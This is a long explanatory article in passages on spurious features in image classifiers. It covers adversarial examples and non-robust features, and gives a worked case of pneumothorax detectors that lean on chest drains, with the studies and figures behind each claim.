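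Neuhaus and colleagues doubt that these spurious features cause failures. They say that adding noise to the spurious or the core features made no significant difference to performance, and that nobody has shown the spurious features can trigger a prediction by themselves. Singla and colleagues' results contradict the first claim for some networks. Noise outside the core regions lowered the accuracy of one ResNet-50 from 92% to 84%, and noise inside them lowered it to 58%. For a transformer called ConViT-S, the same tests lowered accuracy from 93% to 92% and 88%, respectively. The second claim stands, because adding noise to everything outside the core regions cannot show what one spurious feature does alone.

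Singla and colleagues also looked for signs of harm by comparing, for 324 classes, images that the network had wrongly assigned to the class with images that it had assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features had led to the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features probably helped. In one photograph, for example, most of a matchstick lay outside the frame, but it could be recognized by its flame. In the remaining 223 classes, both kinds of feature differed in the same direction, so the comparison gives little evidence about which kind was responsible.

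The workers' labels are therefore a list of suspects, and an incomplete one. They don't include the hummingbird feeder that Neuhaus and colleagues found.

### Over-representation without labels or errors

The method in *SPELUNKA* reports "spurious" associations without using labels or errors. It tests models like CLIP, which can rank a collection of images by how well they match a query. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts attributes such as "smiling" from the captions. The score of an attribute e is

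Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

A clearly positive score counts as a spurious association. For example, the model AIMv2 ranked a set of face photographs for the query "person". Although every photograph showed a person, the share of Asian women was 19 percentage points higher among the top-ranked images than in the whole set, and the share of Asian men was 17 points higher. In a second set of faces, the differences were 17 and 12 points. Across several models, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction in both sets, so most of them seem to come from the models rather than from one set of images.

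The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioning model mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, the expected score is (α − β) times the true difference. With α = 80% and β = 10%, a true difference of 20 points appears as 14, and the direction is right as long as α is larger than β. This formula assumes that the captions are equally accurate for top-ranked images and the rest. If the captioning model detects smiles more reliably in the kind of portrait that the tested model ranks highly, the score will show an excess of smiles even if they are equally common in both groups.

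Even an accurate score shows only that the model associates an attribute with a query. For example, AIMv2 favoured smiling faces for the query "good", but most users would want it to favour them just as much for "happy". In another test, similarity to the 16 attributes with the largest differences predicted which images would rank in the top 5%, with an average AUC of 0.93. This is evidence that the associations are strong, but not that they are wrong.

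*SPELUNKA* acknowledges that the method doesn't assess harm or relevance to the context. Until somebody does, "over-represented" is the more accurate word. Sometimes the assessment is easy. All the face photographs fit the query "person" equally well, so nothing in the query justifies favouring one ethnic group. A preference for smiling faces in a search for good people is also hard to defend, since a smile is little evidence of good character. It is less clear that anyone has reason to object to a preference for other attributes the method found, such as a white shirt.

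### Is spuriousness in the eye of the beholder?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder", because it usually reflects what developers or users expect and is rarely a property of the data alone. Their survey shows that researchers apply different standards, often without stating them. It doesn't show that people would still disagree after agreeing on what a model is for and where they will use it. Once they agree on that, they can often check whether a feature is spurious.

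Suppose the pneumonia network is meant to help doctors at Mount Sinai decide which of their own patients have pneumonia. All these patients are at the same hospital, so signs of the hospital cannot separate the ill from the healthy and are useless for this purpose, regardless of whether they are human-like. Results from Zech and colleagues support this. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.93 on their combined X-rays but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai, almost the same as the 0.802 of a network trained on Mount Sinai alone.

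The bird detector shows how the setting can reverse the answer. It is right on 96.1% of the pictures in which bird and sky are both present or both absent, and on 45% of those in which only one is present. If these conflicting pictures make up a share q of the total, split evenly between birds without sky and skies without birds, then

accuracy = 96.1% − 51.1% × q

A second detector might ignore the sky and be right on 88% of every kind of picture. The first detector is more accurate than this as long as fewer than about 16% of the pictures conflict. In the invented test, 10% did, and the first detector scored 91%. The detector that relies on the sky is therefore the better choice for someone sorting a similar collection of holiday photographs.

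The results would be different at an airport that points cameras at the sky to spot birds near the runway. Every picture shows sky, and if one in ten also shows a bird, the first detector is right only 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5% of the time, while the second is still right 88% of the time.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which errors matter most, as well as on the setting. A conservation group might have a collection in which few pictures conflict with the correlation between birds and sky, but care most about birds nesting on the ground. The first detector misses half of the birds without sky and the second misses 12%, so the group should choose the second even if the first is more accurate overall.

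Stating a model's purpose does not always settle whether a feature is spurious. People who agree on all the facts about nurses and executives may still disagree about what an image generator should draw, and no measurement will resolve their disagreement. Developers may also not know who will use a model later, or may never have asked the people it affects. Bell and Wang mention a proposal to let groups with different interests, including developers and users, define their own tests. If the results differ, an auditor can report the purposes for which the feature is spurious, but has no neutral way to choose between them.

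### Stating the purpose in an audit

Before judging a feature, the auditor should write down what decision the model will inform, what images it will receive, and which errors would do the most damage and to whom. Four questions then cover most cases:

1. Does the feature predict the label in images from the intended setting?
2. Does it tell the users anything they don't already know?
3. Does relying on it lower accuracy on the cases that matter most, compared with a model that ignores it?
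4. Would relying on it treat some people unfairly, even if the correlation holds?

The auditor can answer the first and third questions by measurement, if images from the setting are available. To answer the second, the auditor has to ask the users. The fourth is partly a moral question, and the people responsible for the model should answer it openly instead of leaving it to whoever runs the tests.

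Relevance and human-likeness are most useful earlier, for choosing which features to investigate. For example, a token in the corner of an X-ray is suspicious even before anyone measures its effect. The verdict should name the purpose, as in "spurious for detecting birds near runways", so that anyone who later uses the model for another purpose knows to reassess the feature.

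## Errors that follow a pattern no human can name

The sky, the hummingbird feeder and the metal token are easy to name once somebody notices them. A classifier may also respond to patterns too faint for people to see, and its errors may then recur without sharing any attribute a person could describe. Most definitions of an error slice require the images to share a recognisable concept, so they exclude these failures. Whether that makes the failures any less real depends partly on what the patterns are, and most evidence about them comes from images that researchers deliberately altered.

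### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People could not see any difference, but a network labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A program finds such noise by calculating how each pixel affects the loss for the wrong label, shifting the pixels slightly to lower that loss, and repeating this while keeping the total change below a fixed limit.

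An image altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training sets, and they often give it the same wrong label. Many researchers first assumed that these alterations exploited accidents of one network's training. Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that the networks have all learned the same fragile but useful features.

They define a feature f as any number that a program can calculate from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is

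- *useful* if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- *robust* if that average stays above zero even after someone makes the worst permitted change to every image

Suppose the average is 0.9 for a feature that measures a bird's outline and 0.5 for one that measures a fine pixel pattern. If the worst permitted change lowers the first by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, the outline still predicts the correct label (0.7), but the pixel pattern, which is useful but non-robust, now predicts the wrong one (−0.3).

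This definition doesn't mention people. A change that reverses non-robust features leaves the picture looking the same to us, and Ilyas and colleagues infer from this that people cannot make sense of them. Some of these features could still have a name, just as engineers have a name for compression traces.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else matched the labels:

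1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in ten categories.
2. They took each training picture, for example of a dog, and chose a target category, for example "cat". They altered the picture slightly until the network answered "cat".
3. They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person, it was simply a dog with the wrong label.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

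In one version they chose each target at random. In the other they always changed a given class to the same other class, so every dog became a "cat".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is the lower of the two, but it is stronger evidence because every image in that training set that a person would recognise as a dog was labelled "cat". A network that had learned the shapes would therefore call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network must have learned something that the alterations added to the dog images and that real cat images also contain.

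### Training without the fragile features

The other experiment removed the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network, trained on altered images so that small changes no longer caused errors. For every training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last layer before the output gave nearly the same numbers for it as for the training picture. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Features that the robust network used therefore still matched the labels, while the others came from the unrelated picture and matched them only by chance.

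An ordinary network trained on the adjusted pictures was accurate on normal test images and resisted many adversarial alterations, without any special training. When the researchers used an ordinary network instead of the robust one to adjust the pictures, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore depends at least partly on what the training pictures contain, not only on the training method.

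### Did the first network leak the answers?

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the labels in the first experiment only looked wrong. A trained network had chosen the alterations that went with each label, so the new network could recover what the first network had learned. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another.

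To show that the alterations weren't necessary, Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it got 63.1% of the test pictures right. He used it to label the 50,000 training pictures, then kept only the 18,768 that it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these mistakes got 49.7% of the test pictures right, though none of its training pictures had been altered or correctly labelled. He also used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of real digits.

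In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that distillation of features was what they had proposed. A half-trained network might label a horse in a field "frog" because frogs often appear against green. A second network can then learn that green suggests a frog, which is true often enough to help on real pictures. If the alterations had changed only features that are useless on real pictures, the second network could not have learned anything useful from them.

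*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) supports this reply. Nakkiran altered pictures so that one network would misclassify them but ten similar networks would still classify them correctly. The alterations fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, while ordinary alterations fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these alterations. The network trained on the altered pictures got 2.5% of the real labels right and mostly followed the shapes, calling dogs "cats". Here too a trained network had determined the alterations, but the new network learned nothing useful from them, so a leak alone is not enough.

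Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are quirks of one network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never claimed otherwise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes alterations that use non-robust features from those that don't.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a different leak in the version with random targets. Shapes in that training set have no relation to the labels, so even a slight change towards the shape of a cat creates a faint but valid clue. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to such clues. The fixed rule avoids this problem because the original shapes point strongly to the wrong label, and a slight change cannot outweigh them.

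Simpler evidence comes from pictures with correct labels. Researchers filtered ImageNet pictures so heavily that only the finest detail remained and the pictures looked plain grey. Networks trained on them still classified half of the test pictures correctly. The labels did not come from an earlier network, so they could not have leaked information from one. People could also see the detail when the researchers increased the contrast.

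### Ordinary photographs and medical scans

These experiments show that networks can use invisible patterns, but an auditor needs to know whether such patterns cause errors on ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on the 50,000 unaltered photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The ordinary network was wrong and the robust one right on 2,140 of them (4.3%). Removing the finest detail from these photographs corrected the ordinary network's answer in 31.8% of cases.

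That is about 680 photographs, or 6% of the ordinary network's errors. The filter caused roughly 4,900 new errors among the photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so it would be a poor fix.

It is also unclear whether the 2,140 photographs have anything in common. When the researchers trimmed 2% from the edges of all the photographs, about a third of the 2,140 dropped out of the group, but others replaced them and the total hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures move from picture to picture without disappearing. A simpler explanation is that many of these photographs were borderline cases, which almost any small change could tip either way. The researchers also transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified photograph onto another photograph. The second photograph received the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the detail doesn't produce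 the label "gibbon" wherever it appears. Fine detail probably contributes to these errors, but that doesn't show that they form a single slice.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with wrong-looking labels on five sets of small medical images. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The targets were random, so some of this accuracy may come from the leak that Goh described.

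The researchers also trained robust networks, which rely less on fragile features, and tested them on images altered by blur, noise, compression and similar effects.

| | Original images: ordinary network | Robust network | Changed images: ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 89% | 76% | 25% | 46% |
| Eye scans | 83% | 73% | 28% | 61% |

Mouton and colleagues found the same pattern on most of the other sets, though not on the pneumonia X-rays. Relying on fragile features can therefore produce errors that recur whenever a clinic processes its images differently. Someone who notices the difference in processing can name the condition under which the network fails, such as "compressed images", even if they cannot name the pattern the network has lost.

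### Guessing the network's wrong label

People may understand these patterns better than they realise. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 meaningless images that a network had confidently labelled as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Each person saw the network's label beside a random one and guessed which the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People did better than chance across eight experiments with several kinds of altered or artificial image.

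Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks lack a distinction people make easily, between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without appearing to be one. A network has to choose one of its labels, so it may answer "bagel" for a round golden blob that a person would say only looks like one.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020) think the agreement between people and the network is much weaker than it seems. Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88% of people beat chance when choosing among all 48 labels. By that measure, 45% of people guessing at random would appear to agree with the network. The average person chose the network's label for only 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing, and much of the agreement came from a few images, including one that plainly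 resembled a chain-link fence.

How often people agreed with the network also depended on the labels they could choose from. For a curved orange shape that the network called "volcano", Dujmović and colleagues offered "missile", "lighter" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which could also fit the shape. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were chosen this way, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 50% when they were random. On images the researchers made themselves that looked like television static, agreement was no better than chance.

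The images in these studies mostly had patterns that people could see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the panda picture, where the noise is often too weak to change what a screen displays. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that some subtle alterations do affect people.

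Before declaring a pattern unnameable, an auditor has reason to ask people to guess which wrong label the model gave, offering them plausible alternatives. But someone who correctly guesses "volcano" may still be unable to name the cause of the error or predict which photographs will produce it next.

### Neither signal nor noise

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that some non-robust features are *artefacts*. The debate over adversarial examples has mostly treated these features as either real patterns in the world or meaningless noise. An artefact is a regular, reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world, such as the flare a camera lens adds to a photograph of the sun.

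The Doppler effect is an example. If a train passes at 30 metres per second sounding a 400-hertz horn, a person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as it approaches and 368 as it leaves. A listener who didn't know about the effect might conclude that the horn had changed its note, while one who did could use the shift to calculate the train's speed. Weather radar uses the same principle to measure the movement of rain.

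The Gibbs overshoot is closer to what happens in a network, because it comes from the way a calculation represents a signal. Suppose a signal jumps from −1 to 1 and back at regular intervals. Engineers can approximate it by adding up n smooth waves:

S(x) = (4/π) × [sin x + sin(3x)/3 + … + sin((2n − 1)x)/(2n − 1)]

With five waves, the sum rises to 1.18 just after the jump, although the signal never exceeds 1. With 125 waves, it still rises to 1.18, but closer to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the peak but never removes it. The peak reliably shows where the jump is but overstates the signal's height. In a heartbeat recording, it could help locate the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage would be dangerous.

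If non-robust features are artifacts of the instrument, they can predict labels and still mislead anyone who takes them for properties of cats or diseases. People could also understand them by studying the instrument. For example, early image-generating networks covered their pictures with faint checkerboards, which engineers traced to the step size of one operation and learned to prevent.

One way to look for artefacts is to apply very different methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a by-product of any one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features that were useful to networks trained on labels were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They therefore call these features shortcuts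 specific to a training method. That fits Buckner's suggestion but doesn't prove it, because a method may fail to pick up a real pattern. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed that only some network designs might learn these features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer something close to a theory of such artefacts. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. The overlap rarely matters, because few features are active at once. But suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. An attacker who raises each of those by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target feature, perhaps enough to change the answer. The combined change looks like noise to people because it mixes small amounts of many unrelated features.

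In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition, or overlap between features, made the networks more vulnerable to altered inputs, and that training for robustness reduced superposition. They examined a real network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network meant to separate the overlapping features. In the last stage of the network they studied, altered images activated 351 of these features on average, compared with 126 for unaltered images. They could not vary superposition directly in real networks, so they don't know how much of the vulnerability it explains. If they are right, some unnameable patterns are mixtures of features that people could name individually.

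### Green and grue

Even if a pattern is not an artefact, there may be reasons to trust a human concept more. Buckner connects this question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after that date, and nobody takes it seriously.

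Descriptions of errors have the same problem. Suppose that by the end of 2026 an auditor has confirmed that the bird detector misses birds in images without sky. The results fit the description "birds in images without sky until the end of 2026, and birds in images with sky from then on" just as well, but no auditor would plan next year's tests around it.

The date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject the word, because "green" can be defined with a date too. Suppose "bleen" means blue before the date and green after it. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it, and complain that "green" was the artificial word. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning that people have long used it in their predictions. Buckner points out that this habit could be a historical accident.

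The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave a better basis for trusting the groupings that come naturally to us. Evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, and ancestors who grouped things usefully were more likely to survive, which gives us some reason to trust that sense. Quine also thought that mature sciences gradually replace it with the concepts their successful theories need.

Goodman and Quine give different reasons to prefer a description such as "birds without sky" to an unnamed pattern. On Goodman's view, people have already made many successful predictions with "bird" and "sky", but a pattern taken from a network could become as well established through use. On Quine's view, human concepts deserve the most trust where our ancestors needed them, as with animals and landscapes, and less for chest X-rays or compressed files, which played no part in human evolution. Both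 views allow that an unnamed pattern could predict errors better than any human concept.

Non-robust features also differ from "grue" in that an auditor can test today whether a pattern is lasting or temporary, whereas no observation made before the date can separate "green" from "grue". The patterns in the medical images predicted labels on new images of the same kind but mostly failed after blur or compression, so an auditor can measure how far to trust them.

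### Does a systematic error need a human concept?

Some researchers include a human concept in the definition of a slice. Otherwise, anyone could call a set of unrelated errors a slice, such as the nine birds that the detector missed. But a program can also guard against this by specifying in advance which new images belong to a group, so that the group can be tested like any other. Requiring a concept makes the verdict depend on who is looking. A radiologist may easily see what a group of X-rays has in common when a computer scientist can't, and the blurred background that heatmaps didn't show is easy to name once someone points it out.

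Others can treat the concept as a practical need. Developers need a description of the pattern to know which images to collect, as with the stop signs in snow, and to judge whether the reliance behind the errors is acceptable. Some repairs work without a description, such as training for robustness, which makes a network rely less on fragile features that nobody has named. On the tissue slides, however, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 12.5 percentage points.

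Ilyas and colleagues come closest to saying that people cannot name these patterns because of their own limits as observers. They call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, since features count as fragile only under a notion of similarity that people chose. By comparison, many birds see colours that people cannot, and their feathers have real markings in those colours. This comparison is persuasive for detail that becomes visible at higher contrast. It is weaker for artefacts such as the Gibbs overshoot, which is not in the original signal for even a better eye to see.

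If a fixed rule picks out new images on which the model does clearly worse, the failure should count as real even if no one can describe what those images have in common. A name still matters for understanding the failure and for most ways of acting on it.

### Testing a group that nobody can describe

To test whether errors follow a pattern that no one can name, an auditor can train a small program to predict them from the model's embeddings, then run it on new images. Suppose the program flags 100 of 1,000 new bird pictures, and the model misses the bird in 40 of the flagged pictures (40%) and 45 of the other 900 (5%). If the labels have been checked, that difference is strong evidence that the failure isn't due to chance.

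The program may have flagged blurred, distant and half-hidden birds together, so the flagged group isn't yet evidence of a single pattern. The auditor can try small changes on the flagged pictures, such as removing fine detail, recompressing the file or trimming the edges. The auditor should also try each change on a control group of other missed birds, since any change will correct some errors by luck. If one change corrects far more errors in the flagged group than in the control group, that is evidence of a shared cause.

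The auditor can then retrain the detector and test a different design on the same pictures. If only the original detector fails on them, the pattern probably comes from that network. If all the detectors fail, people who know the subject or the cameras should look at the pictures more closely. If they still can't name the pattern, the developers can keep the program as a warning system and have a person check every picture it flags.

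## Collapsed lungs and chest drains as a worked case

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill within hours if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on later X-rays. Classifiers trained to detect pneumothorax have repeatedly done worse on patients without a drain, many of whom still need treatment. Researchers have studied this failure since at least 2019, so there is evidence on nearly every judgement an auditor has to make.

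### What a radiologist noticed in 2019

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues gave the best-known account in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). *Hidden stratification* is their term for unrecognised subsets within a class that can affect a model's performance and the patients who depend on it. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, and a copy of CheXNet, then a widely used network.

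A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. A radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | Not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUC is again the share of pairs in which the ill patient scores higher than the healthy one. Unlike the AUC, the last column exaggerates the difference, because 80% of the cases had a drain. If both groups were compared with the same false alarms, a network that detected them equally well would still score about 0.69 on the cases without a drain.

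Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also checked whether a simple clustering program could have found the pattern. Drains appeared in 17% of the cases in its high-error cluster and 84% of those in its low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the same program failed to separate out the images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

### Faulty labels for collapses and drains

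A program had extracted the pneumothorax labels from radiologists' reports, and such labels are often wrong. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked 120 X-rays from two similar collections. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than half of the pneumothorax labels in one collection and fewer than 40% in the other.

Kale and Bajwa (2026) point out in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* that some X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in ChestX-ray14 were taken after treatment, when the air had gone but the drain was still in place. A network that reacts to the drain is marked correct on these images. Correcting the labels would turn those correct answers into false alarms and lower the network's score.

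The drain labels are uncertain too. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of their pneumothorax cases, while later studies of other parts of the same collection found them in 43% to 63%. The 2019 figures are also not quite consistent with each other. If cases with and without drains are compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC must be the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, that gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, but the reported figure is 0.87, which would require drains in about 59% of cases. The figures may come from slightly different sets of X-rays.

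None of this accounts for the gap. Random mistakes in the drain labels would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) also closely reproduced the 2019 result using drain labels produced by a program trained on another hospital's reports.

### Chance and harder cases

The radiologist got the idea from the network's own errors, so X-rays from elsewhere are a fairer test. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) tested several networks on 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital. People had checked each image for collapses and drains. One network, Algorithm 1, had an AUC of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.79) on collapses with a drain and 0.60 (0.56 to 0.65) on those without. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

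The Munich data count against the explanation that collapses are harder to see in patients without drains because they are smaller. Among patients with one collapsed lung, the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 40% of those with a drain and 41% of those without, and over 2 cm in 28% and 32%, respectively. The two groups could still differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients were.

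### Who can name the group

A radiologist named this group by looking at the errors, but seeing a drain takes much less training than diagnosing a collapse. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people without medical training studied guidelines and then labeled tubes. On one collection, their agreement with the existing drain labels was 0.72, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A drain detector trained on their labels did about as well when tested against a radiologist's labels as against their own. However, the two annotators had put real effort into learning the task, and the study set aside the X-rays they were unsure about.

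Laypeople can therefore learn to see that a group of X-rays lacks a certain tube. But they may not realise that the group is important because the missing tube means the patient is untreated.

Non-experts can also find new patterns. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a slice discovery method on a classifier for atelectasis, a different kind of lung collapse. They noticed that the groups where the classifier performed best and worst differed in how many X-rays showed heart monitor cables. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays they checked from the worst group and 10% of those from the best.

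### Patients from other hospitals

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on X-rays from two sources.

| Test X-rays | AUC with a drain | AUC without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Six models of the CLIP type also did worse without drains in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025).

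Not every network fails this way. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) describe a system that first locates the lungs and then examines small patches of them, and they report that it performs similarly with and without tubes. The failure is therefore avoidable, and an auditor has to test each network for it.

How researchers choose the healthy patients can also hide the problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found AUCs of 0.84 with drains and 0.81 without in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. But they seem to have compared ill patients with drains only to healthy patients with drains, and ill patients without drains only to healthy patients without them. If everyone in a comparison has a drain, the drain can't help tell them apart, so even a network that relies heavily on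 drains could show a small gap between the two AUCs. A program labelled the drains in healthy patients, and it had missed a drain in three of the five X-rays the researchers inspected.

When Rueckel and colleagues compared patients who had a collapsed lung but no drain with patients who had a drain but no collapse, Algorithm 1 could no longer tell which patients had a collapsed lung. Its AUC reached 0.86 when they compared patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain with healthy patients who had no drain.

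### Erasing the collapse and keeping the drain

These comparisons strongly suggest that the networks rely on the drain, but patients with drains differ from other patients in many ways. An edited X-ray can keep most of those differences fixed. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to remove the collapse from X-rays that also showed a drain. Generators tend to erase the drain as well, because they have learned to associate the two. RadEdit therefore uses one mask for the area to change and another for the drain, which has to stay.

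This produced 628 X-rays with a drain and no collapse, compared with only 16 real ones in the test set.

| Network | Accuracy on real test X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to detect pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Also trained to outline the collapse and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first network still reported a collapse in about 82% of the edited X-rays. The second network correctly reported no collapse in most of the same images, so any traces of the collapse that survived the editing can't explain most of the difference between the networks. For the first network, the drain and whatever else remained in the picture were usually enough to trigger the diagnosis. The experiment doesn't show what happens if someone removes the drain and leaves the collapse.

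A model can detect a drain without relying on it to identify a collapsed lung. Kale and Bajwa tested a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL, on 150 X-rays labelled as pneumothorax. It flagged a drain in 53% of them, but it didn't recognise any collapsed lungs in their tests.

### Can a network use the drain and still recognise the disease?

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy ones had a drain. When only the ill test patients had drains, the network's AUC was 0.995. When only the healthy ones had drains, its AUC was 0.23, which means it usually ranked a healthy patient as more likely to be ill than an ill one.

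Kina and Petersen explain this as a matter of calibration. With equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, a training X-ray with a drain has a 75% chance of showing a pneumothorax, and one without has a 25% chance. A network that estimates probabilities well has to start from these different rates. To see what the rest of the X-ray indicates, one can convert each score r to the score it would have if half the patients in its group were ill:

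r′ = (r / π) / [r / π + (1 − r) / (1 − π)]

where π is the share of ill patients among those with, or those without, a drain. For example, a score of 60% for a patient with a drain becomes 33%, while a score of 40% for a patient without one becomes 67%. The second patient now ranks as more likely to be ill.

Kina and Petersen adjusted the scores with a method based on this idea, which raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 without retraining the network. In the easy test, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The network had therefore also learned something about the disease, but the drain's effect on the scores had hidden it. The test set had only 100 X-rays, and the adjustment works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

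### Is the drain spurious?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a spurious correlate, but the statistical definition doesn't clearly support that label. The drain and the collapse are causally linked, because a collapse leads a doctor to insert a drain. The correlation is also likely to hold in other hospitals, since drains are a standard treatment. In Munich, 75% of patients with one collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 13% of patients without a collapse. A radiologist would also take a drain as a hint that the patient had a collapsed lung. The drain does fail the relevance criterion, however, because it is part of the treatment and not of the disease.

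The classifier's purpose shows more clearly whether the drain is a spurious cue. Hospitals might use a classifier to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first. In Munich, X-rays with a collapse waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although reading one takes a minute or two. The patients who most need an early reading are those whose collapse nobody has noticed, and they don't have a drain for it. A network that gives X-rays with drains a higher score would tend to put treated patients ahead of them. The drain is therefore spurious for this purpose, even though it predicts the label well.

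A drain would, however, be useful evidence for a program that searches old records for patients who have ever had a pneumothorax. The evidence would be imperfect, since doctors also use drains for other conditions.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician identified the drain as a likely problem, and an AI coding agent built a classifier meant to ignore it. The partial correlation between the classifier's predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On patients without drains, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.90 at a hospital in Nagoya and from 0.87 to 0.96 on another external dataset. The agent had changed several parts of the training at once, so some of the improvement may have other causes. The classifier's instructions for users recommend it for emergency patients and for check-ups before a drain is inserted,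 but warn that nobody has validated it for patients who already have one.

### One failure with two descriptions

The drain is the suspect feature, but "collapsed lung without a drain" is a genuine clinical group. Doctors would want to know how well a classifier does on it even if no network had ever reacted to a drain.

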